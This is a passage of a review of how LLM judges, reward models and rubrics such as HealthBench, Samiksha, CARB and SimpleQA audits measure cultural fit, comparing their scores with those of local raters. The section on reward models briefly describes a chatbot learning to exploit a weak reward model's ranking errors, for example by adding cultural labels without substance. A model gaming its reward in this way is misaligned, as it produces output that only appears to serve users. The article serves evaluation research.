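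The choice of examples also mattered. When Gemma saw only examples of thin errors, its recall fell in four of the five thick categories.

### When people and judges rank models differently

*Samiksha*, by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, is a much larger comparison from India, with 150,000 assessments by native speakers and 1.6 million by LLM judges. The benchmark has 23,785 questions about health, law, education and finance in 11 languages, including Indian English. Its partners are Microsoft, the Collective Intelligence Project and Karya. Karya recruited the human raters and supplies data for AI training and evaluation, so it has an interest in showing that human raters are needed.

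The rubric is general and has four parts. For content and for language, raters tick any problems they see on a short list, and the response gets 3 points on each for no problems, 2 for one and 1 for two or more. Raters also rate, on three-point scales, how far they would trust the answer and how well it reflects their local context. The overall score is the average of the four.

Kendall's tau between people and judges was .27. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. People assessed 14 models, which make 91 pairs, so a tau of .27 means that about 58 pairs are in the same order and 33 are reversed.

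The most striking disagreement was over GPT-5, which the LLM judges ranked first and people who scored one answer at a time ranked last. Bhat and colleagues suspect that the judges favour something in how GPT-5 writes. When the researchers read its answers closely, they found them wordy, full of jargon and poorly adapted to Indian users.

But when people chose the better of two answers, GPT-5 came second of 14. Counting faults may lower the score of a long answer that people would still prefer to a less detailed one. Whether the judges misjudged GPT-5 therefore depends on whether its makers want to know how many faults its answers have or how often people prefer them. A judge can match people's choices between two answers well but differ widely from the scores they give to individual answers.

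The human scores were also close together. The best model averaged 2.68 and GPT-5 scored 0.25 points lower, so a change in rank can reflect a small difference in score.

Human raters saw larger differences between models on local context than on any other part of the rubric. The LLM judges found little to criticise, giving an average of 2.72 out of 3 and a top score of 2.99. Some answers to Bengali questions recommended payment services used in Bangladesh, although the users were in India. Native speakers in India could see the mistake, but the judges had not been told where the users lived and had only the language to go on. Stating the user's location in the judge's instructions would be an easy first improvement.

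The judges agreed with one another 92% of the time when comparing pairs of answers, but this is little reassurance because they could all share the same wrong preference. A panel of judges would then repeat the mistake and make the result look more reliable.

Examples of human marking helped more. Bhat and colleagues showed two judge models human-marked answers from the same language and subject area, using only answers on which two people had fully agreed. Tau rose by 80% for the weaker judge, Sarvam-M, and by less for the stronger one. In Sarvam-M's ranking, GPT-5 fell from first to sixth. The researchers still conclude that judge models can't replace people.

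### Ranking and level

A judge can fail in two separate ways. It may put responses in the wrong order, or it may put them in the right order but score them all too high or too low. Suppose local raters and two judges score four drafts of an email to a Korean manager from 0 to 100, with a pass mark of 60:

| | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 | Draft 4 | Average | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
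| Local raters | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 50 | |
| Judge A | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 75 | 1 |
| Judge B | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 50 | 0 |

Judge A correctly picks the best draft but passes all four, including the two that people would fail. Judge B reports the right pass rate of 50%, but passes the worst draft and fails Draft 3. A few local scores are enough to correct Judge A, because doubling its score and subtracting 100 gives the people's score for every draft, but no such formula works for Judge B.

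Both failures appear in *Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI-generated stories about living with diabetes. Nineteen people from five African communities scored 199 illustrated stories, each rating those about their own community. The stories about the Xichangana community in Mozambique were in Portuguese, and the rest were in English. Five LLM judges used the same 0–100 rubric, and the researchers averaged three runs of each. In the table, GPT-5.5's average is the human raters' average plus the reported difference.

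| Community | People's average | GPT-5.5's average | Five judges' averages minus people's | Judges' correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 57.4 | 60 | +1 to +7 | .67 to .80 |
| Luo | 65.6 | 62 | −6 to +6 | .82 to .89 |
| Kikuyu | 76.2 | 61 | −16 to −2 | .50 to .64 |
| AmaXhosa | 62.8 | 63 | −1 to +15 | .26 to .40 |
| Xichangana | 24.5 | 61 | +36 to +45 | .39 to .51 |

For the AmaXhosa stories, GPT-5.5 resembles Judge B. Its average score matches the human raters' average, but its correlation with their scores is only .28. Inconsistent human scoring can't fully explain such a low correlation, because the average of the two AmaXhosa raters' scores had a reliability of .77, which would allow a correlation of up to about .88 (the square root of .77).

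All five judges gave the Xichangana stories far higher scores than local participants did. The participants objected to Brazilian-sounding Portuguese and to a character wearing a hat at a medical consultation, which they considered disrespectful. The judges may have missed such faults because the text was fluent and the pictures plausible. The correlations between the judges' and participants' scores were also moderate at best, partly because participants gave nearly all the stories low scores, leaving little difference to detect.

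GPT-5.5's averages all fall between 60 and 63, while the human raters' averages range from 24.5 to 76.2. Someone who relied on GPT-5.5 would conclude that the stories served all five communities about equally well. Some of the variation in the human scores may come from differences in how strict the raters were, since no group scored another group's stories. Even so, GPT-5.5's scores don't reveal a problem that the Xichangana raters saw in almost every story.

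A correction that works for one community can make the model's scores less accurate for another. Subtracting 36 points from GPT-5.5's scores would make its Xichangana average match the local raters' average, but would lower its Kikuyu average to 25, about 51 points below the local raters'. Each community therefore needs its own set of local scores.

The study also helps interpret the F1 of .51 from *JuICE*. People highlighted the words that made a story feel connected to their culture, and pairs of people from the same community reached an average F1 of only .42. The task was different, but the result shows that two local readers often mark different passages, so a perfect F1 isn't a realistic target. When the researchers ran an LLM judge three times, its runs matched one another at .78. A judge's consistency across runs therefore doesn't show whether local people would agree with its marks.

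### When a judge's scores train a model

Developers also use automated scores to train chatbots. A reward model scores a chatbot's responses, and the chatbot learns to produce responses that score higher. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark for reward models. It covers everyday knowledge, values, safety and language across ten cultures, each with its own language.

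Each of CARB's 8,576 items has a prompt, one good response and three bad ones. The reward model has to pick the good one, so guessing would score 25%. The best model, Qwen3-235B, scored 76.5%, and the best model built specifically to output reward scores reached 73.0%. Values were the hardest area. These results are from September 2025, and newer models may do better.

The researchers created the bad responses by giving models reference material that didn't match the prompt's culture. CARB therefore mainly tests whether a reward model can detect content from the wrong culture. Detecting that a factually correct response has the wrong tone, or that a response leaves out something a local reader expects, is a different task.

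CARB scores predicted the results of training. Zhang and colleagues trained the same chatbot with 17 reward models and tested each version on three cultural benchmarks. CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the results, while scores on a translated general-purpose benchmark explained less than 10%. However, GPT-4o marked the responses on two of the three cultural benchmarks (the third had fixed answers), so some of the correlation could reflect preferences that GPT-4o shares with the reward models.

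For training, how a judge ranks responses matters more than how high it scores them. The method in this study generates several responses to one prompt, subtracts their average score from each score and divides by the spread of the scores. Judge A's scores of 60, 70, 80 and 90 would therefore give the same training signal as the local raters' scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80, while Judge B would reward the worst response as much as the best.

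Training also makes ranking errors more harmful, because the chatbot learns to exploit them. Zhang and colleagues looked for such weaknesses by editing responses in four ways. One edit changed the central cultural fact, and the others removed an explicit label for the culture, changed the language or rephrased the text. A good reward model's score should change a lot after the first edit and hardly at all after the others. The best models' scores followed this pattern, but weaker models' scores often changed more after the superficial edits.

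A chatbot trained with a weak reward model could learn to mention "Korean culture" in every email without learning how Koreans write to a manager. Ochieng and colleagues found a similar fault, which they call forced insertion, in their stories. One story had a single Kikuyu name in a setting otherwise drawn from other cultures, and the name felt "thrown in".

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to write out cultural criteria before choosing a response. On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB, a small Qwen model improved from 62.6% to 78.8%. Another method reached 75.5% with comparable data and a model of the same size, so the data probably account for most of the gain. The new models were also less sensitive to superficial edits, but a model that writes its own criteria still can't include a custom it hasn't learned.

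### Which marking a judge can take over

Before a model judge replaces local raters, it should mark a sample of responses that at least two of them have marked without seeing its marks. If the judge agrees with each rater about as well as the raters agree with each other, replacing one of them loses little. The best judge in Akyürek and colleagues' legal and financial benchmark passed this test, while CCBench's judge failed it. Raters should also write down errors and omissions before they see any list from a model, or the sample will miss the faults that models tend to overlook.

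A fairly small sample is enough if the aim is only to correct the judge's average score. If the difference between the judge's scores and local raters' scores has a standard deviation of 15 points, about 35 responses from each community would estimate the average difference to within 5 points (1.96 × 15 / √35 = 5.0). Checking whether the judge ranks responses as local raters do takes a larger sample. A correlation of .40 from 40 stories has a 95% interval of about .10 to .63, so the judge could be nearly useless or fairly good. The check also has to be repeated for new models, because a judge that handled older writing styles well may overrate a new one. It has to be repeated even more often when the judge's scores are used in training.

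The evidence for replacing local raters with a model is strongest for self-contained criteria about facts. Innodata's experts, marking pass-or-fail criteria blind, agreed with its model judges 92.4% of the time, though this is the company's own figure and also covers other kinds of criteria. Finding factual errors without a list of criteria is harder, and even the best judge in *JuICE* missed about 3 in 10 cultural inaccuracies. A model judge is still useful there as an additional reader, since local people confirmed most of the errors that models proposed.

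The evidence doesn't support replacing local raters with a language model for judgements about tone, connotation and missing context. A rubric writer can sometimes turn such a judgement into a self-contained criterion, such as "Does not present the scent of jasmine as simply pleasant", so that the model doesn't need to know what the scent is associated with. For the Korean email, a model could check the date and the honorific ending *-nim*, but Korean office workers would still need to decide whether the email is polite enough to send.

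## Can a rubric be applied consistently and still measure the wrong thing?

A judge can apply every criterion exactly as written and still give a good answer a low score if whoever wrote the criteria had a different reader in mind. Agreement statistics can't reveal this fault; only comparing the rubric's scores with local judgement can. The clearest cases are in health, where good advice depends on a country's laws, hospitals and food.

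### A chatbot in Mumbai

Myna Bolo is a WhatsApp chatbot on sexual and reproductive health, built by a local charity, the Myna Mahila Foundation, for women in an underserved community in Mumbai. Dey, S and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for the foundation, tested it with OpenAI's HealthBench in *Beyond the Rubric*. They used GPT-4 to pick out 637 HealthBench conversations on these subjects, had two people check the selection, and kept the 330 that consist of a single question. Myna Bolo answered 244. It couldn't answer the other 86, mainly because they concerned places outside its knowledge base or needed specialist knowledge.

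HealthBench's automated grader gave the 244 answers consistently low scores, though the paper doesn't publish them. Two of the authors, both native Hindi speakers with training in public or reproductive health, then read the answers and found many of them accurate and appropriate for India. The paper gives seven examples:

| Question | Myna Bolo's answer | Criterion it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Is breastfeeding in public legal? | No Indian law forbids it, and a shawl gives privacy | Says that "at least in the US" the law protects it |
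| Which fish are safe in pregnancy? | Rohu, katla, pomfret and other low-mercury fish | Lists fish to avoid, such as king mackerel and tilefish |
| What does an IUD cost? | Free in government hospitals; the device costs 150–300 rupees in a shop | Explains US-style insurance cover and costs "up to $1,300" without it |
| What does IVF cost? | 100,000–250,000 rupees per cycle | Gives estimates for "America, UK, Europe, Asia, and Africa" |
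| Which medicines or home remedies help with depression after birth? | Warm milk, meditation and herbal tea, and a doctor if it doesn't pass | Names prescription drugs such as sertraline |
| Is a period two weeks late normal? | Lists causes, and suggests a pregnancy test "if there's a chance" | Gives next steps, "such as taking a pregnancy test if sexually active" |
| "heavy bleed 48 need red flags??" | Reads 48 as hours | Says heavy bleeding "may be normal at age 48" |

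### Where the fault lies in each case

Dey and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to a Western bias in the rubrics, but the seven cases have different causes.

The criteria on breastfeeding and IUDs are flawed because they give credit for facts about the United States, although neither question names a country. Those facts would be of little use to someone in Nairobi or Mumbai.

The IVF criterion is reasonable for HealthBench's own purpose. When a user's location is unknown, it makes sense for a chatbot to give prices for several regions. HealthBench's physicians didn't know where the user lived, but Myna Bolo's makers know that its users live in Mumbai. The problem here comes from using the rubric outside the setting it was written for. If the prompt had included "I live in Mumbai", a physician would presumably have written a different criterion.

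In the question about heavy bleeding, "48" could mean hours or years, but the criterion accepts only one reading. A fair criterion would accept either reading or a request for clarification.

The late-period answer seems to meet its criterion as written, since it names pregnancy as a possible cause and suggests a test. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) reprints HealthBench's instructions to its grader, under which a response needn't include every example that follows "such as". Dey and colleagues explain that "if there's a chance" avoids presuming sexual activity, a good reason for the wording where premarital sex is taboo. But the low mark looks like a grader's mistake, which a better grader could correct without any change to the rubric.

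In the other two cases, the rubric's criticism is reasonable. The answer about fish doesn't name any species to avoid, so it would also fail a criterion that listed high-mercury fish sold in Mumbai. The woman asking about depression had been crying every day since giving birth two weeks earlier. Myna Bolo told her that this was normal and that she should see a doctor if the feelings didn't go away. Its makers had designed it not to suggest medication. That policy is defensible, but it isn't a cultural difference, and a doctor in any country might want a more urgent answer.

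Seven chosen examples can't show how much of the low scoring comes from unsuitable criteria. Dey and colleagues don't say how many of the 244 answers lost marks this way, and each example shows only one criterion. The reviewers also knew about the low scores when they read the answers. Low scores are normal on HealthBench even in the original English version, where GPT-4.1 averaged 0.479 out of 1.

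### How HealthBench's makers checked it

HealthBench has a stronger claim to global coverage than most benchmarks. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed its 5,000 conversations with 262 physicians across 60 countries. That is still only about four physicians per country on average. Each conversation has its own rubric, with criteria weighted from −10 to +10 under five headings: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. One of the benchmark's seven themes is global health, with 1,098 conversations, so it is meant to test, among other things, whether advice fits local conditions.

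OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the grader for HealthBench and, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), later validated it against physicians' agreement with one another. That check shows whether the grader applies a criterion as a physician would, but not whether the criterion belongs in the rubric. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival benchmark, objects that HealthBench's physicians wrote and weighted criteria without giving the evidence behind them. *GAPS* derives its own criteria from medical guidelines, which would remove unsupported criteria, but guidelines differ between countries.

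Some rubric faults have nothing to do with the country where the rubric is used. When Japanese physicians adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for *JHealthBench-L*, they found a rubric on postpartum depression that gave 7 points for suggesting that the user split or skip a dose, but deducted 10 for recommending this without advice from a psychiatrist. Another rubric deducted 8 points for telling a caller what to do while an ambulance was on its way. One criterion elsewhere ended mid-sentence: "Uses heavily technical terms like." The physicians flagged 67 items in their final review, and about a third of the problems came from the original rubrics.

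### The same answer under two rubrics

*Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark* (Hisada, Endo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by part of the same team, estimated how much of HealthBench would suit Japan. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified 82.1% of the conversations, but only 39.1% of the criteria, as directly applicable. No medical expert checked these classifications.

The second figure probably exaggerates the problem. The three counts for criteria add up to exactly 5,000, the number of conversations, so the model evidently gave each rubric a single label. A rubric needs adjusting if even one of its criteria does. If 7% of criteria were unsuitable and scattered at random, only 39% of 13-criterion rubrics would have none (0.93 to the power of 13).

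*JHealthBench-L* offers a better test. Hisada and colleagues took 44 conversations that needed no changes for Japan and had a model mark the responses twice, once with machine-translated criteria and once with criteria that physicians had adapted. Some verdicts change whenever a model marks again, so the criteria worded identically in both sets serve as a baseline.

| Criteria | Verdicts that changed |
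|---|---|
| Same wording in both versions | 7.3% |
| Wording changed for any reason | 17.7% |
| Adapted specifically to Japan | 25.5% |

In one case, a user reported acute chest pain. Claude Opus 5.5 advised calling 119 for an ambulance, which is correct in Japan. Its response scored 0.51 with the translated rubric and 0.84 with the adapted one, although only 4 of the 25 verdicts differed. The original conversation was in Brazilian Portuguese, and its rubric gave 9 points for Brazilian emergency numbers. The translators kept this criterion even though they had changed the setting to Japan.

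Averages hide such errors. Across the 44 conversations, the new criteria raised scores by only 0.018, and the 95% interval includes zero. Over all 79 conversations, the translated and adapted versions ranked about 14 of the 153 pairs of models differently (Kendall's tau was .817). The gaps between models also changed, so a similar ranking isn't enough to show that translation was adequate. Claude Opus 5.5 led Qwen3-8B by 0.197 with the translated version and by 0.296 with the adapted one, in which physicians had also edited some of the conversations.

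### Criteria that look neutral

Oh and colleagues argue that criteria such as "well structured", "engaging" or "natural" carry cultural assumptions, though less obviously than a country-specific detail such as an emergency number. They cite research suggesting that Western readers often prefer concise, linear writing, while readers in some East Asian countries sometimes favour a more dialectical style. They add that a chatbot's cheerful "Good question!" is grammatical in Korean but sounds awkward. A criterion on directness would penalise the Korean email's remark about the weather. Their position paper, *Culture is Everywhere*, reports no experiments, so the argument still needs to be tested for each criterion.

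HealthBench scores responses on completeness, a criterion that both Dey and colleagues and Hisada and colleagues criticize. Dey and colleagues report that many HealthBench rubrics call for long explanations, including how common a condition is, how to prevent it, helplines and insurance. Their user research found that women in the community, some with limited literacy, prefer short answers with clear next steps and warning signs. An answer that met every criterion might therefore be worse for these women than one that met half.

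In the 2025 Japanese study, a user with sickle cell anaemia couldn't see a doctor straight away and asked which painkillers to buy. LLM-jp-3.1, a Japanese model, named two common ones and said to contact a clinic if the pain didn't improve. It lost marks for leaving out doses and danger signs such as chest pain and fever. The women in Mumbai also wanted warning signs, so that criticism holds there too. Completeness therefore combines at least two demands, one for warning signs, which suits both places, and one for background material, which suits only some readers. A hurried reader in Boston may want the same short answer, so the difference isn't purely cultural.

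A doctor could object that this argument makes it too easy to excuse bad answers. If every standard is cultural, the makers of a chatbot that omits danger signs can say that their users like brevity. Oh and colleagues say they don't mean "uncritical acceptance of all cultural norms", but they give no rule for deciding which norms to accept. Parrish and colleagues separate harm from custom, which gives a workable rule. A criterion stays if leaving out the content it requires could harm the reader, with local details such as the ambulance number filled in. Local readers decide on the other criteria.

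### A rubric for auditing benchmarks

Some researchers look for hidden assumptions by applying a rubric to the benchmark itself. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) does this with SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. The paper's rubric has six parts, each scored from 0 to 2, where higher is worse. A program scored every question, then two people scored a sample of 52 and discussed their disagreements. The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha after that discussion.

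| What the part looks for | Average score | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| A Western setting | 0.15 | .44 |
| Dependence on English-language sources | 1.00 | .57 |
| A demand for exactly one answer | 0.29 | .94 |
| Individuals credited instead of groups | 0.07 | −.24 |
| The Global South missing or seen through a colonial lens | 0.08 | −.40 |
| Oral or community knowledge excluded | 0.18 | .76 |

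The strongest finding, which doesn't depend on the rubric, is that 117 of SimpleQA's 128 questions about Colombia ask when a municipality was founded. Zahra and colleagues traced these to one contributor. A count by country would suggest good coverage of the Global South (broadly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America), but without Colombia, only 5.4% of the questions are about the Global South.

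The rubric itself has serious problems. Every question scored 1 on the part about English-language sources, so that part can't distinguish one question from another. All 600 prompts in a second sample, taken from the chatbot comparison site Chatbot Arena, also scored 1 on it, although 142 of them weren't in English. The two human raters evidently did see differences between questions on this part, because alpha couldn't have been calculated if both had given every question a 1.

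That constant score also produces most of the gap in the audit's main comparison. To show that their rubric could recognise good questions, Zahra and colleagues wrote 50 of their own, on subjects such as oral traditions and community knowledge. These averaged 0.64, against 1.78 for SimpleQA. But all 50 scored 0 for dependence on English-language sources, which accounts for 1.00 of the 1.14-point gap. On the other five parts together, the new questions averaged 0.64 and SimpleQA averaged 0.78, a small difference given that the new questions were written to do well.

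Two parts of the rubric have negative alphas, so the raters agreed less than chance would predict, even after discussing their marks. Zahra and colleagues acknowledge that these parts need more work. The rubric can also reward the wrong change, because lower scores are better and SimpleQA could improve its score by replacing questions about Pakistani politics with questions about television shows. A question about when a Pakistani politician became Speaker of the National Assembly got 7 points, the highest total in the set, while questions about television shows averaged 1.3.

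### Small changes of format

A measurement can also go wrong because it depends on details unrelated to culture. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's full text instead of its number. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reversing the options could therefore make a model seem to adopt another country's opinions.

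They also asked GPT-4o whether it would rather save lives in one country or another. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, it favoured some countries. When given a neutral fifth option, it chose that option every time. This is good evidence against a fixed ranking of nationalities, but it doesn't prove that the model values all lives equally, because a neutral option also lets it avoid the question.

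The survey results don't transfer directly to rubrics, because a model that writes an email has no list of options to choose from. The closest equivalent would be to reword the request and score the new email, which Khan and colleagues didn't test. In a more relevant experiment, they had models judge pairs of job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. Of the six contrasts tested, the models' preferences changed significantly on three when they compared two letters instead of rating each alone, on three when they were asked for reasons first, and on five when the number of points on the scale changed. An LLM judge that scores politeness from 1 to 5 could well be just as sensitive to how the rating is set up.

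Yes-or-no criteria avoid the choice of scale, but scores still depend on the grader and its settings. In the *JHealthBench-L* project, physicians and models graded 77 responses using the same rubrics. With reasoning off, Qwen3.8-27B scored the responses an average of 5 points lower than the physicians on a 100-point scale. With medium reasoning, it scored them 8 points lower, and GPT-6.1-Sol scored them 22 points lower. The choice of grader can therefore change a score far more than adapting the criteria did, which raised the average by 1.8 points. Khan and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be steadier. They also caution that their results don't make such evaluations fundamentally invalid.

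### Checks that would expose these faults

Researchers have tried four kinds of check, though not all on the same rubric.

| Check | What it can reveal | Who has tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Review by people who didn't write the rubric | Contradictions, reversed weights, leftover foreign details | Hisada and colleagues (2026) |
| Responses already known to be good or bad | Criteria that good responses fail or bad ones pass | Zahra and colleagues, in part |
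| One response marked under two rubrics | Criteria that suit only one place | Hisada and colleagues (2026) |
| Comparison with users' own judgements | Criteria that don't matter to users, and needs that nobody wrote down | Bhat and colleagues, in part |

Hisada and colleagues had two outside physicians check each adapted rubric without knowing whether a model or a fellow physician had written each criterion. Both approved 93.6% of the criteria. They flagged 14.1% of those that an earlier physician had kept as plain translations, compared with 5.0% of those taken from a model's adapted draft. But every reviewer was a Japanese physician, so the review would probably have missed assumptions that Japanese physicians share but a patient or nurse might have noticed.

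Scoring responses of known quality would settle the main doubt about the Mumbai study. Indian doctors could write good answers to the same 244 questions, and copies with deliberate errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that the doctors' good answers averaged 45% and Myna Bolo's averaged 30%. Most of the chatbot's lost marks would then be for things that Indian doctors don't say either, and it would be only 15 points below a good local answer. If the doctors averaged 90% instead, the rubric would be largely sound and the chatbot weak. Hisada and colleagues mention that *ClinConsensus*, which covers current Chinese medical practice, calibrates its scores against physicians' answers. The 50 questions by Zahra and colleagues are a weaker version of this check, because the people who designed the rubric also wrote the questions.

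The Japanese comparison used a translated rubric and an adapted version of it, so both started from the same list of criteria. Having doctors in India and Japan write separate rubrics for one question and mark the same answer with each would reveal more. Criteria that appeared in both rubrics would be good candidates for use elsewhere. An answer that passed in one country and failed in the other would show where advice has to differ.

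Users' judgements are the hardest to collect. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Hadfield and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version of Samiksha for health questions in India, in which community members and civil-society groups helped to decide what to test and how to score it. This involves users in the design but doesn't show whether the scores match what users think of the answers. The later version by Bhat and colleagues compared model judges with native speakers, but those speakers weren't necessarily people who needed the advice.

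Dey and colleagues didn't ask the women who use Myna Bolo about the 244 answers. They could have said whether an answer was clear and whether they would act on it, but few could have told whether it named the right fish. A study could ask each woman what she would do after reading an answer, then ask a doctor whether that would be safe.
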